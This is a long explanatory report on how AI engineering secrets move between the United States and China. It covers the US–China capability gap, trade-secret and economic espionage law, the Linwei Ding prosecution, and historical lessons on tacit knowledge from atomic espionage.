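# AI engineering secrets between the United States and China: espionage, hiring and visas

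## What is secret in an advanced AI system, and how far apart the two countries are

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a handful of companies in the United States and a larger group in China. AI engineering secrets are the files, methods, data and hardware designs that these companies use to build their models and keep private. Some of this knowledge moves between the two countries lawfully, when a researcher takes a new job or a company publishes a paper, and some is stolen. American companies have been ahead so far, so people in Washington worry mostly about knowledge reaching China. People in that debate often claim that stolen secrets, or insiders who pass them on, could bring Chinese companies level with American ones, and that the United States could protect its secrets by admitting fewer Chinese students and engineers.

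Both claims depend on what there is to steal, and on how far apart the two countries are to begin with.

### How a large model is made

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. The program turns input text into numbers, combines these with the numbers on the list, and uses the result to predict the next fragment of text. Making a good model means finding good values for the numbers on the list.

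Engineers first choose the architecture, which determines how many numbers the model will contain and how the program combines them. They collect and clean trillions of words of text. Next, in pre-training, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the training program adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the correct prediction more likely. After trillions of words, the model can write fluently and answer questions on most subjects. Pre-training uses a huge amount of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

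In post-training, the next stage, the model trains on worked examples of the tasks its makers care about, people or other models rate its answers, and software scores it on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This stage can change a model a good deal. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the second as a further post-trained version of the first, with 3 trillion parameters (the engineers' word for the numbers on the list). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published the day the model came out, reports that it scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the best American model had 58.

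Once a model is finished, the company can keep the model's numbers on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which makes the model "closed", or publish them for anyone to download, which makes it "open-weight". The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed, while Chinese companies more often publish theirs. Alibaba, however, sold its Qwen3-Max only as a service.

### What a rival could want

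Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) distinguishes the model itself from the three inputs used to make it: algorithms, data and hardware.

The model itself is the **model weights**, a file of the trained numbers. Toner says the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which is consistent with 3 trillion numbers taking up 3 terabytes at one byte each, or 6 at two bytes each. That would fit on a few portable drives, though getting it out of a company's network unnoticed is harder. Anyone who has the file has the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can modify the model or build on it.

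Someone who has a model's weights also needs chips to run it and people who can set it up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lawfully ran a Chinese model this way for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the open weights from a public website, loaded them onto cloud servers with Nvidia chips, and reproduced scores that the developer had reported, without using the developer's own service. This would be somewhat harder for a thief, since published weights come with instructions and a stolen file might not. The weights also don't contain the data or training steps that produced them, so they are of limited help in making the next model.

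**Algorithmic secrets** are the unpublished methods, designs and practical findings used to build and train models. They include architectures, training recipes (which steps, in which order), know-how and ideas that nobody has tried yet. These secrets can be far smaller than a terabyte file. Toner points out that one may be a single sentence in an internal document or chat. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information of this sort. Researchers also take such knowledge with them when they change employers.

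A few methods that companies have made public give an idea of what these secrets look like. When Moonshot was accused of copying other models, it credited Kimi K3's gains to four innovations of its own. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) lists them as a new optimiser (the rule for how far to adjust each number in the model), a mixed form of attention (the step that works out which earlier words matter), a change to how the results of that step carry forward through the network, and a design that switches on only part of the network for each word. Each could be described to a specialist quickly.

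Algorithmic secrets can also substitute for a lot of chips. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 and Grok 3 scored 138.7. They came out within weeks of each other, but Grok 3 took nearly ninety times as much compute to train. The comparison is rough, because Grok 3's compute figure is an estimate and R1 worked through problems at length before answering, while the version of Grok 3 tested did not. But R1's ability to do this is itself the product of a training method. Researchers sometimes combine methods and chips into one quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the training uses it. The holder of an algorithmic secret still needs the compute, the data and engineers good enough to make the idea work, but the idea may stay useful for several generations of models,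 while a weights file will not.

**Training data** ranges from the bulk text used in pre-training, much of it scraped from the open internet, to small, expensive collections of examples written by experts and rankings of one answer against another. A rival would find these small collections hard to assemble. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies datasets to leading American labs, and Toner judges that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. A stolen dataset saves a rival the cost of making one, but the rival still needs compute and a recipe to train a model on it.

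**Chip and data-centre designs** are the blueprints for the hardware. The former Google engineer Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026, had taken files that were largely about Google's own AI chips. A chip design lets a competitor skip years of design work, but the competitor still needs someone to manufacture the chip. Toner notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the overwhelming share of the factories that can make the most advanced ones. A data-centre design shows how to link, cool and schedule many thousands of chips so that they work as one machine, which is useful to a company that already has the chips to fill it.

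So three of the four assets are of little use without a lot of compute, and even stolen weights need some. China is short of compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These figures count where the chips are, which can differ from who uses them, but the ratio is about seven to one, so China would still have much less even if the figures were off by a good deal.

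### The labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Three American labs stand out in particular: OpenAI (which makes GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. xAI, Meta and Amazon also train large models.

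China has more competing AI developers than the United States, and their ranking changes more often. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, DeepSeek makes the models of that name, and Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, makes GLM. Alibaba makes Qwen, and Xiaomi and MiniMax also compete. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. This imbalance matters for espionage because the most valuable secrets are kept in very few places and many companies would like to have them.

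### The capability gap at the end of 2026

The capability gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a given measure. One of the newest estimates, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a long-run index from Artificial Analysis, and the first closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before 3 December. The leader on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

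That number needs careful handling. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the same method gave 64 days. Kimi had not got any worse in the meantime; 29 days had gone by without a better Chinese model to download. Measure just after a Chinese release and the gap looks small, measure just before the next one and it looks large. There is also a choice about what to measure from. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so, as scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the analyst has to take the leading model just above the laggard, or the one just below, or fit smooth lines through both sets of scores. Raschka takes the first model at or above, a rule that can only err towards a short gap. (Here the error is probably small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 were about level.)

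The gap has been wider over a longer period. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, it put the best open-weight models four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, so this gap is roughly the same as the one between Chinese and US models.

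A gap in points converts only roughly into a lag in months. According to Epoch AI's figures, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap would represent nearly seven months of progress, but the measured lag was four months. The top score rises in jumps, gaining several points in one day and then nothing for weeks.

Percentages are a worse measure of the gap because a small one can sound like parity. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that Chinese models had come within about 3 percent of American ones, the smallest difference on record. On Epoch AI's index, 3 percent of the record score is about 5 points, or more than four months of progress at the usual pace, so the state newspaper's figure may be consistent with the American estimates.

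The choice of test makes a larger difference than any of this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or near copies of them, intentionally or not. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model scored 91.4%, level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of six months. In an earlier test, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

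The gap also varies by skill. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

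A gap of about four to eight months therefore seems a safer estimate for late 2026 than three. It could widen, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as the possible upper end and names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, but a lab does not release a model on the day it finishes one. It may spend months on testing, or keep its strongest model for its own staff. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American lab uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and a Chinese lab releases an equally good model three months after that. The published gap is three months. The real gap is seven months if the Chinese lab released its model at once,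 or five if it waited two months. In general, the real gap is the published gap plus the American delay minus the Chinese delay, and outsiders know neither delay. There is some reason to think the American delay is not trivial, since Toner told the Senate that frontier companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. The real gap is the relevant one for theft, because a spy inside a lab would copy the newest model, or the plan for the next one, rather than the version on sale.

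Knowledge passes between the two countries' labs in several ways. An outsider can break in and steal a copy. A recruited insider with authorised access can hand it over. A company can hire a researcher, who brings what they know. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Labs also publish some of their methods.

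## When taking knowledge becomes a crime: trade secrets, ordinary skill and economic espionage

Hiring is the hardest of these routes to judge from outside. An engineer who leaves an American lab for a Chinese company can lawfully bring years of experience, but engineers occasionally take files too, which is usually illegal. Whether an engineer has committed a crime depends on what they took and how. For economic espionage, the most serious charge, it also depends on whom they meant to benefit.

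### What counts as a trade secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 provides the federal definition of a trade secret. Almost any business or technical information can be one, including source code, a chip layout or a list of failed experiments. The information must have actual or potential economic value because outsiders don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret.

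Trade secret rights are weaker than patent rights. A patent owner has to publish the invention, but can stop anyone else from using it for about twenty years, even people who came up with it on their own. A trade secret owner publishes nothing, but has a claim only against people who obtained the secret improperly or broke a duty to keep it. Anyone may take apart a product they bought lawfully to see how it works, or reach the same result through their own research. If a lab in Hangzhou independently finds a training method that a lab in San Francisco has kept secret, the Hangzhou lab has done nothing wrong. If it then publishes the method, the San Francisco lab loses its trade secret protection.

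"Reasonable measures" need not be perfect. At the San Francisco trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, his lawyers disputed whether Google had met this condition. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents at issue, that some of these carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published some of the contents in its patents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that the defense also disputed the documents' value, comparing what Ding took, in its opening statement, to one piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure.

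The jury convicted Ding anyway. The puzzle comparison was not a very strong legal argument, because a secret doesn't have to be valuable on its own to someone with no chips. It's enough that it could save time for a competitor who has them. The point about patents is better, since copying what a patent already discloses isn't stealing a secret. But it only helps with the documents it applies to, and the jurors had to mark on the verdict form which of the 105 documents they considered trade secrets.

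### Theft and economic espionage

Taking a trade secret can be either of two federal crimes. The first is theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832). A person commits it by knowingly taking, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without authorisation, intending to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, as almost anything at a frontier lab would.

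Economic espionage, under section 1831, covers the same acts when the person intends or knows that they will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) explains that the last term includes any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A company can therefore qualify even if the state doesn't directly own most of its shares.

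| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind |
| Must the thief intend or foresee harm to the owner? | Yes | No |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |
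| Maximum fine per count for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Prosecutors don't have to show that a foreign government ordered the theft or received anything from it. Ding's lawyers argued the opposite in 2025, when they asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments. He found that it was enough to intend or know that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, and that the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as financial. But a benefit solely to China as a country or to Ding himself would not be enough.

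"Industrial espionage" is an everyday term that covers both crimes and isn't a separate offence. The owner of a secret can also sue, under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The owner then only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, whereas prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge can order the defendant to return files or pay damages, but can't imprison anyone for taking the secret.

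### What an employee may take along

American courts have long held that the general knowledge, skill and experience a person gains in a job belong to that person, even if the employer paid for the training. Engineers can't unlearn what a job taught them, so they could hardly change jobs within their own field if employers owned that knowledge.

It is hard to say where general skill ends and a trade secret begins. Someone who has supervised fifty large training runs may be able to tell from the shape of a curve that the next one is about to fail, and that ability is general skill. The exact settings a lab has chosen for its next model, after months of trials, are a trade secret. A less clear case is a researcher who remembers that one of three plausible methods failed at large scale, and so doesn't try it in a new job. The old employer could reasonably call this an expensive finding, and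 the researcher could reasonably call it experience. A court would consider how specific the information is, how widely people in the trade know it, and whether the employer treated it as secret.

Memorising a trade secret doesn't give someone the right to use it. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a memorised client list could be a trade secret, just as a written one could. But memorisation is much harder to prove than a file transfer, so cases tend to rely on evidence of transferred files.

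In August 2022, the chairman of a Chinese start-up that wanted to hire Ding asked him whether Google's internal library was confidential. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), a report from the trial, quotes his reply that the documents were, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". He was about half right, because he could have taken his skill to a new job. But the specific unpublished designs would still have belonged to Google, whether he had them on a disk or in his memory. In any case, he was still working for Google at the time.

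California adds a second protection for people who change jobs. Many American states let employers ask for a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some period after leaving. California law makes these agreements void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. A researcher there can resign and join a competitor immediately, and the ban makes no exception for Chinese competitors.

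Courts in some states may block a researcher from taking a new job if it would inevitably lead them to use their former lab's secrets, but California's courts reject this theory of "inevitable disclosure". The Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids federal judges to restrict someone's employment merely because of what that person knows, without evidence of threatened misuse. Chinese employers, by contrast, can bar senior technical staff from joining competitors for up to two years if they pay them compensation during that time. A California lab can still rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, but neither stops a researcher from leaving.

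### United States v. Linwei Ding

Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 to study, and worked for two chip-design companies before joining Google in 2019. There he worked on the systems that connect thousands of AI chips so they can train one model together. In 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who later introduced him to six companies. Most of these introductions led to nothing. According to The Wire China, one company thought his experience was too closely tied to Google's in-house systems.

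Ding's first Chinese venture was Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security and encryption start-up that needed a chief technology officer. He spoke to its chairman, Yuan Ye, in May 2022. On 21 May he began uploading confidential Google documents to a personal cloud account. In June Rongshu offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,000, and he accepted. He continued uploading until the spring of 2023, by which time he had copied 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages.

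The government's case focused on 105 of these documents. They described the design of Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built on graphics processors. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, they also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. In the terms of the previous section, Ding took hardware and data-centre designs and the software that runs on the hardware, but not model weights.

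After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ding and Yuan planned a second venture, which Yuan named Zhisuan, or "smart computing". They sought $5 million to $8 million to build software for managing clusters of AI chips, but the large venture funds they met in April 2023 didn't invest. The two men then seem to have parted. Ding won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator founded by the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi, and set up Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October. MiraclePlus took a 7 percent stake. In November, at an event for investors in Beijing, Ding showed a slide about Google's computing platform with the words "Replicate and upgrade it". Another slide listed potential customers, some of them state-owned, including the supercomputer maker Sugon.

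He also applied in late 2023 to a talent programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district, one of many Chinese schemes that offer experts incentives to bring their work to China. He proposed in his application to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In December he downloaded the Google files from the cloud account to his own computer, and resigned less than two weeks later.

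Someone outside Google then told the company about the presentation. Google cut off Ding's access, and FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. Prosecutors charged him in March with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they raised this to seven, one for each category of secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage.

#### What the jury heard

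Prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that it is not a crime to leave Google to start a company in China, or to want to help China succeed. The government said the crime was building that company on Google's technology. Defence lawyer Lora Krsulich accepted that Ding had copied notes and started a business, but asked what connected the two. The defence said he had kept the notes to remember his own work.

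Prosecutors never showed that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone, or that he had opened the files after uploading them. They relied instead on timing, arguing that Ding uploaded more documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. Their expert witnesses testified that the files would let a competitor skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer. The defence's expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate even parts of the system.

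The jury didn't need to settle that disagreement to decide the theft charges, because a person can steal a secret and then fail to make anything of it. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jurors found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

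#### Why the espionage convictions fell

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Chhabria had doubted the prosecution from early on. Law360's *USA v. Ding* quotes him as saying at an April 2025 hearing that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country. But he did not side with the defence on everything. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he upheld the theft convictions later that month, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

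The espionage counts had a timing problem. They required proof that Ding intended or knew, when he stole the secrets, that the Chinese government would benefit. He had finished uploading by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies dated from the following autumn.

Prosecutors made two arguments to close this gap. At a hearing in May 2026, they argued that Ding committed the same crime again when he downloaded the files in December 2023. By then, he did have contacts with state bodies. Chhabria didn't accept this, since Ding already had the files. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* quotes him as saying that he didn't understand how moving stolen material "to a different medium" could be theft. In June, Boome argued instead that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned as early as May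 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies. Chhabria said it would be a "real stretch" to find that Ding had this intent when he uploaded the files, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

Boome's argument had some basis. People seldom write their intentions down, so juries often infer intent from later conduct. But that inference gets weaker as more time passes between the act and the later conduct. The job offer from Rongshu and the plans for Zhisuan dated from the same months as the uploads, so the theft counts were much easier to prove.

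On 20 August Chhabria overruled the jury and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found that even in the autumn of 2023, the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that he meant to give the secrets to an official, according to the extract from the order in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

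This reasoning could matter for other AI cases. If an engineer stole secrets for a private Chinese company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, prosecutors would have a case for theft, but to prove espionage under Section 1831 they would need evidence that the engineer intended the theft to benefit the Chinese state or knew that it would. Many American officials find the distinction artificial, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. They may well be right that a stolen secret could reach the state, but that wouldn't prove what the engineer intended or knew. Another judge could see the evidence differently, since one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind the others.

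#### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives the fine as $25,000. The sentence may have been set a day short of a year because Ding has a green card. Under US immigration law, a theft offence with a prison term of at least a year counts as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid.

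The sentence is light compared with those in similar cases. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files on self-driving cars from Google and later worked for Uber, received 18 months for a single count, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump later pardoned him. Chenguang Gong, who stole designs for missile-detection sensors from a company in California, received 46 months, according to the department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Federal sentences for theft depend heavily on the estimated value of what was stolen, so their length is a poor guide to a case's importance for national security.

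The US government could also impose sanctions, which didn't depend on the criminal court. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding: Shanghai Zhisuan, the MiraclePlus management company, two MiraclePlus funds, and a partnership that one of the funds owned. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

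The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It covers foreign people and companies that take part in, support or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, the theft must be reasonably likely to threaten, or have materially contributed to a threat to, national security, foreign policy, the economy or financial stability. The State Department makes this judgement without a jury. It first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools called Operation Zero. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* describes this as another insider case, in which the broker allegedly bought software exploits from Peter Williams, an Australian former general manager at the company that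 owned them.

The sanctions therefore reached further than the criminal case. No court has convicted MiraclePlus, and at trial the prosecutors presented it as one of the parties Ding deceived. They said he had shown it a product demonstration built on Google's technology and had named as a referee a Google vice-president who had never met him. The sanctions will seem reasonable to people who think investors should check where a founder's technology comes from, but not to those who want proof of knowledge before punishment.

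Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported when the sanctions came out. Prosecutors can also appeal this kind of acquittal, because a higher court could restore the jury's guilty verdict without a new trial.

### A state buyer, a corporate defendant and two American rivals

Walter Liew's case is a much clearer example of economic espionage. Liew, an engineer in California, recruited employees of the chemical company DuPont to obtain its process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Between 1998 and 2011 he signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received a 15-year sentence. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) notes that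 no federal jury had convicted anyone of economic espionage before. Liew had contracts with a state-owned customer while he was obtaining the secrets, and prosecutors had no similar evidence against Ding.

Convicting the customer proved much harder. The Justice Department charged the Pangang companies in 2012, then spent years arguing over whether it had served the papers properly and whether the companies had immunity as part of a foreign state. It won on immunity, and the trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the department dropped the case for good, without giving a reason, according to Sidley.

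The government had more success against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. On 24 November 2026, after an 11-week trial, a federal jury in New York found it guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiring to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and breaking US sanctions on Iran. The jurors acquitted Huawei of conspiring to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the lead charge, under which prosecutors had portrayed the whole company as a criminal enterprise. Davis (2026), in *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*, reports that Huawei's lawyer regarded the racketeering acquittal as a victory.

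The secrets in the Huawei case concerned technology such as network routers, antennas and a robot for testing phones, so the verdict is of little use as evidence about AI. It does show that an American court can hold a company responsible for what its employees do on its behalf. A conspiracy charge rests on an agreement to steal, whether or not the theft succeeds. The court can fine a convicted company, and the fines rise with the value of the secret. Because the trade secret charge was for theft rather than economic espionage, prosecutors didn't have to prove intent to benefit the Chinese government.

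Many disputes over AI secrets do not involve China. In August 2025 xAI filed a civil suit in a federal court in California against its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI sought to recover its information and keep a competitor from using it. Someone who copies files in the way xAI alleged can be liable whether the new employer is in the United States or China. Levandowski's case shows that a move between American companies can also lead to a criminal conviction.

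### From remembering an idea to copying a file for a ministry

The examples below involve a hypothetical engineer who is thinking of moving to China from a lab in California. The lab has found an unpublished way to train models with a third less compute. The examples range from clearly lawful to clearly criminal and do not cover export controls, which are a separate body of law.

1. She joins a Chinese lab and brings her judgement about which experiments are worth running. This is lawful. Her general skill is her own, and a non-compete agreement would be void.

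2. She teaches her new colleagues a method from a paper that her old lab published. This is lawful too, since the lab gave up any secret in it by publishing.

3. The Chinese lab notices how cheap the American lab's models have become, guesses that a better method exists, and finds it without any help from her. Again this is lawful, because independent discovery is a proper way to learn a secret.

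4. She tells her colleagues not to bother with an approach that looked promising, because she remembers it failing. This is the hardest example. It could be ordinary experience or a trade secret, depending on how specific her advice is and how much others in the field already know. A lawsuit is possible but a prosecution seems unlikely.

5. She rebuilds the new method from memory, settings and all. She has probably misused a trade secret, and her old lab could sue. It could also be a crime if she knew that the information was secret and meant her new employer to profit from it, though without files this would be difficult to prove.

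6. While still at the old lab, she copies internal documents to a personal account, purely to keep a record of her own work. She has very likely broken her employer's rules. She has not committed theft under section 1832 unless she means someone other than the lab to profit. Ding offered this explanation and the jury didn't believe him.

7. She copies the same documents while negotiating a job with a start-up that could use them. This is theft of trade secrets, with up to ten years in prison for each count, even if she never opens the files again. It makes no difference whether the start-up is American or Chinese.

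8. Some months after copying them for a private Chinese start-up, she begins looking for customers among state-owned companies. This is still theft. By Chhabria's reasoning it isn't economic espionage, because she formed the plan to deal with the state after she had taken the files.

9. She agrees to supply the design to a Chinese ministry, and then copies the file. This is economic espionage, with up to 15 years for each count. It remains so if the FBI arrests her at the airport and the ministry never receives a page.

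## Written knowledge and unwritten skill: what past espionage achieved

Linwei Ding's jury could convict him of theft without deciding how useful his files would have been to a competitor. But whether stolen secrets could bring Chinese AI companies level with American ones depends on how useful such files are. That depends largely on how much of an engineering team's knowledge is written down. Governments have stolen technical plans many times, and historians, sociologists and economists have studied how much the thefts helped them.

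### Tacit knowledge, absorptive capacity and secrecy

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and children learn by trying and falling off. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* that began as a 1995 article, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and then copy and send as documents or computer files.

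Knowledge can be tacit without being secret. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. But other laboratories often failed to build one without help from one of Lawrence's students, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Other knowledge is secret but not tacit, such as a one-sentence finding in a lab's internal chat. A spy can easily steal it, and the recipient can understand it as well as the owner can.

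A recipient's ability to use stolen information is called its absorptive capacity. A chip blueprint, for example, is far more useful to a company that already designs chips than to one that doesn't. Absorptive capacity can also make up for missing tacit knowledge, because engineers who have solved similar problems can often work out the steps a document leaves out.

### Stolen plans for the atomic bomb

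MacKenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate an explosion, and that designers learn to judge what the models miss by working beside experienced colleagues and watching tests. Dennis adds that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

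The designers had a reason to exaggerate the importance of this judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for a skill that people can learn only from tests is a good argument against a ban. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that the judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to trust written code more.

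The history of the first atomic bomb supports the same conclusion. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought that once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium, making a bomb from it would be fairly simple. Their first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems nobody had foreseen.

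The Soviet Union then tried to copy the result from documents. No Soviet scientist had worked at Los Alamos, and nobody from the American project joined the Soviet one. But Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. In the second half of 1945 the material reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work. His team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

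The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about four years later, which was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. The Soviets had to build an industry to make plutonium. They also had to learn to cast large, uniform blocks of high explosive and set them off at almost the same moment, so that the blast would squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. Khariton asked for 70 people for the design laboratory but needed many times that number. He later said that his scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

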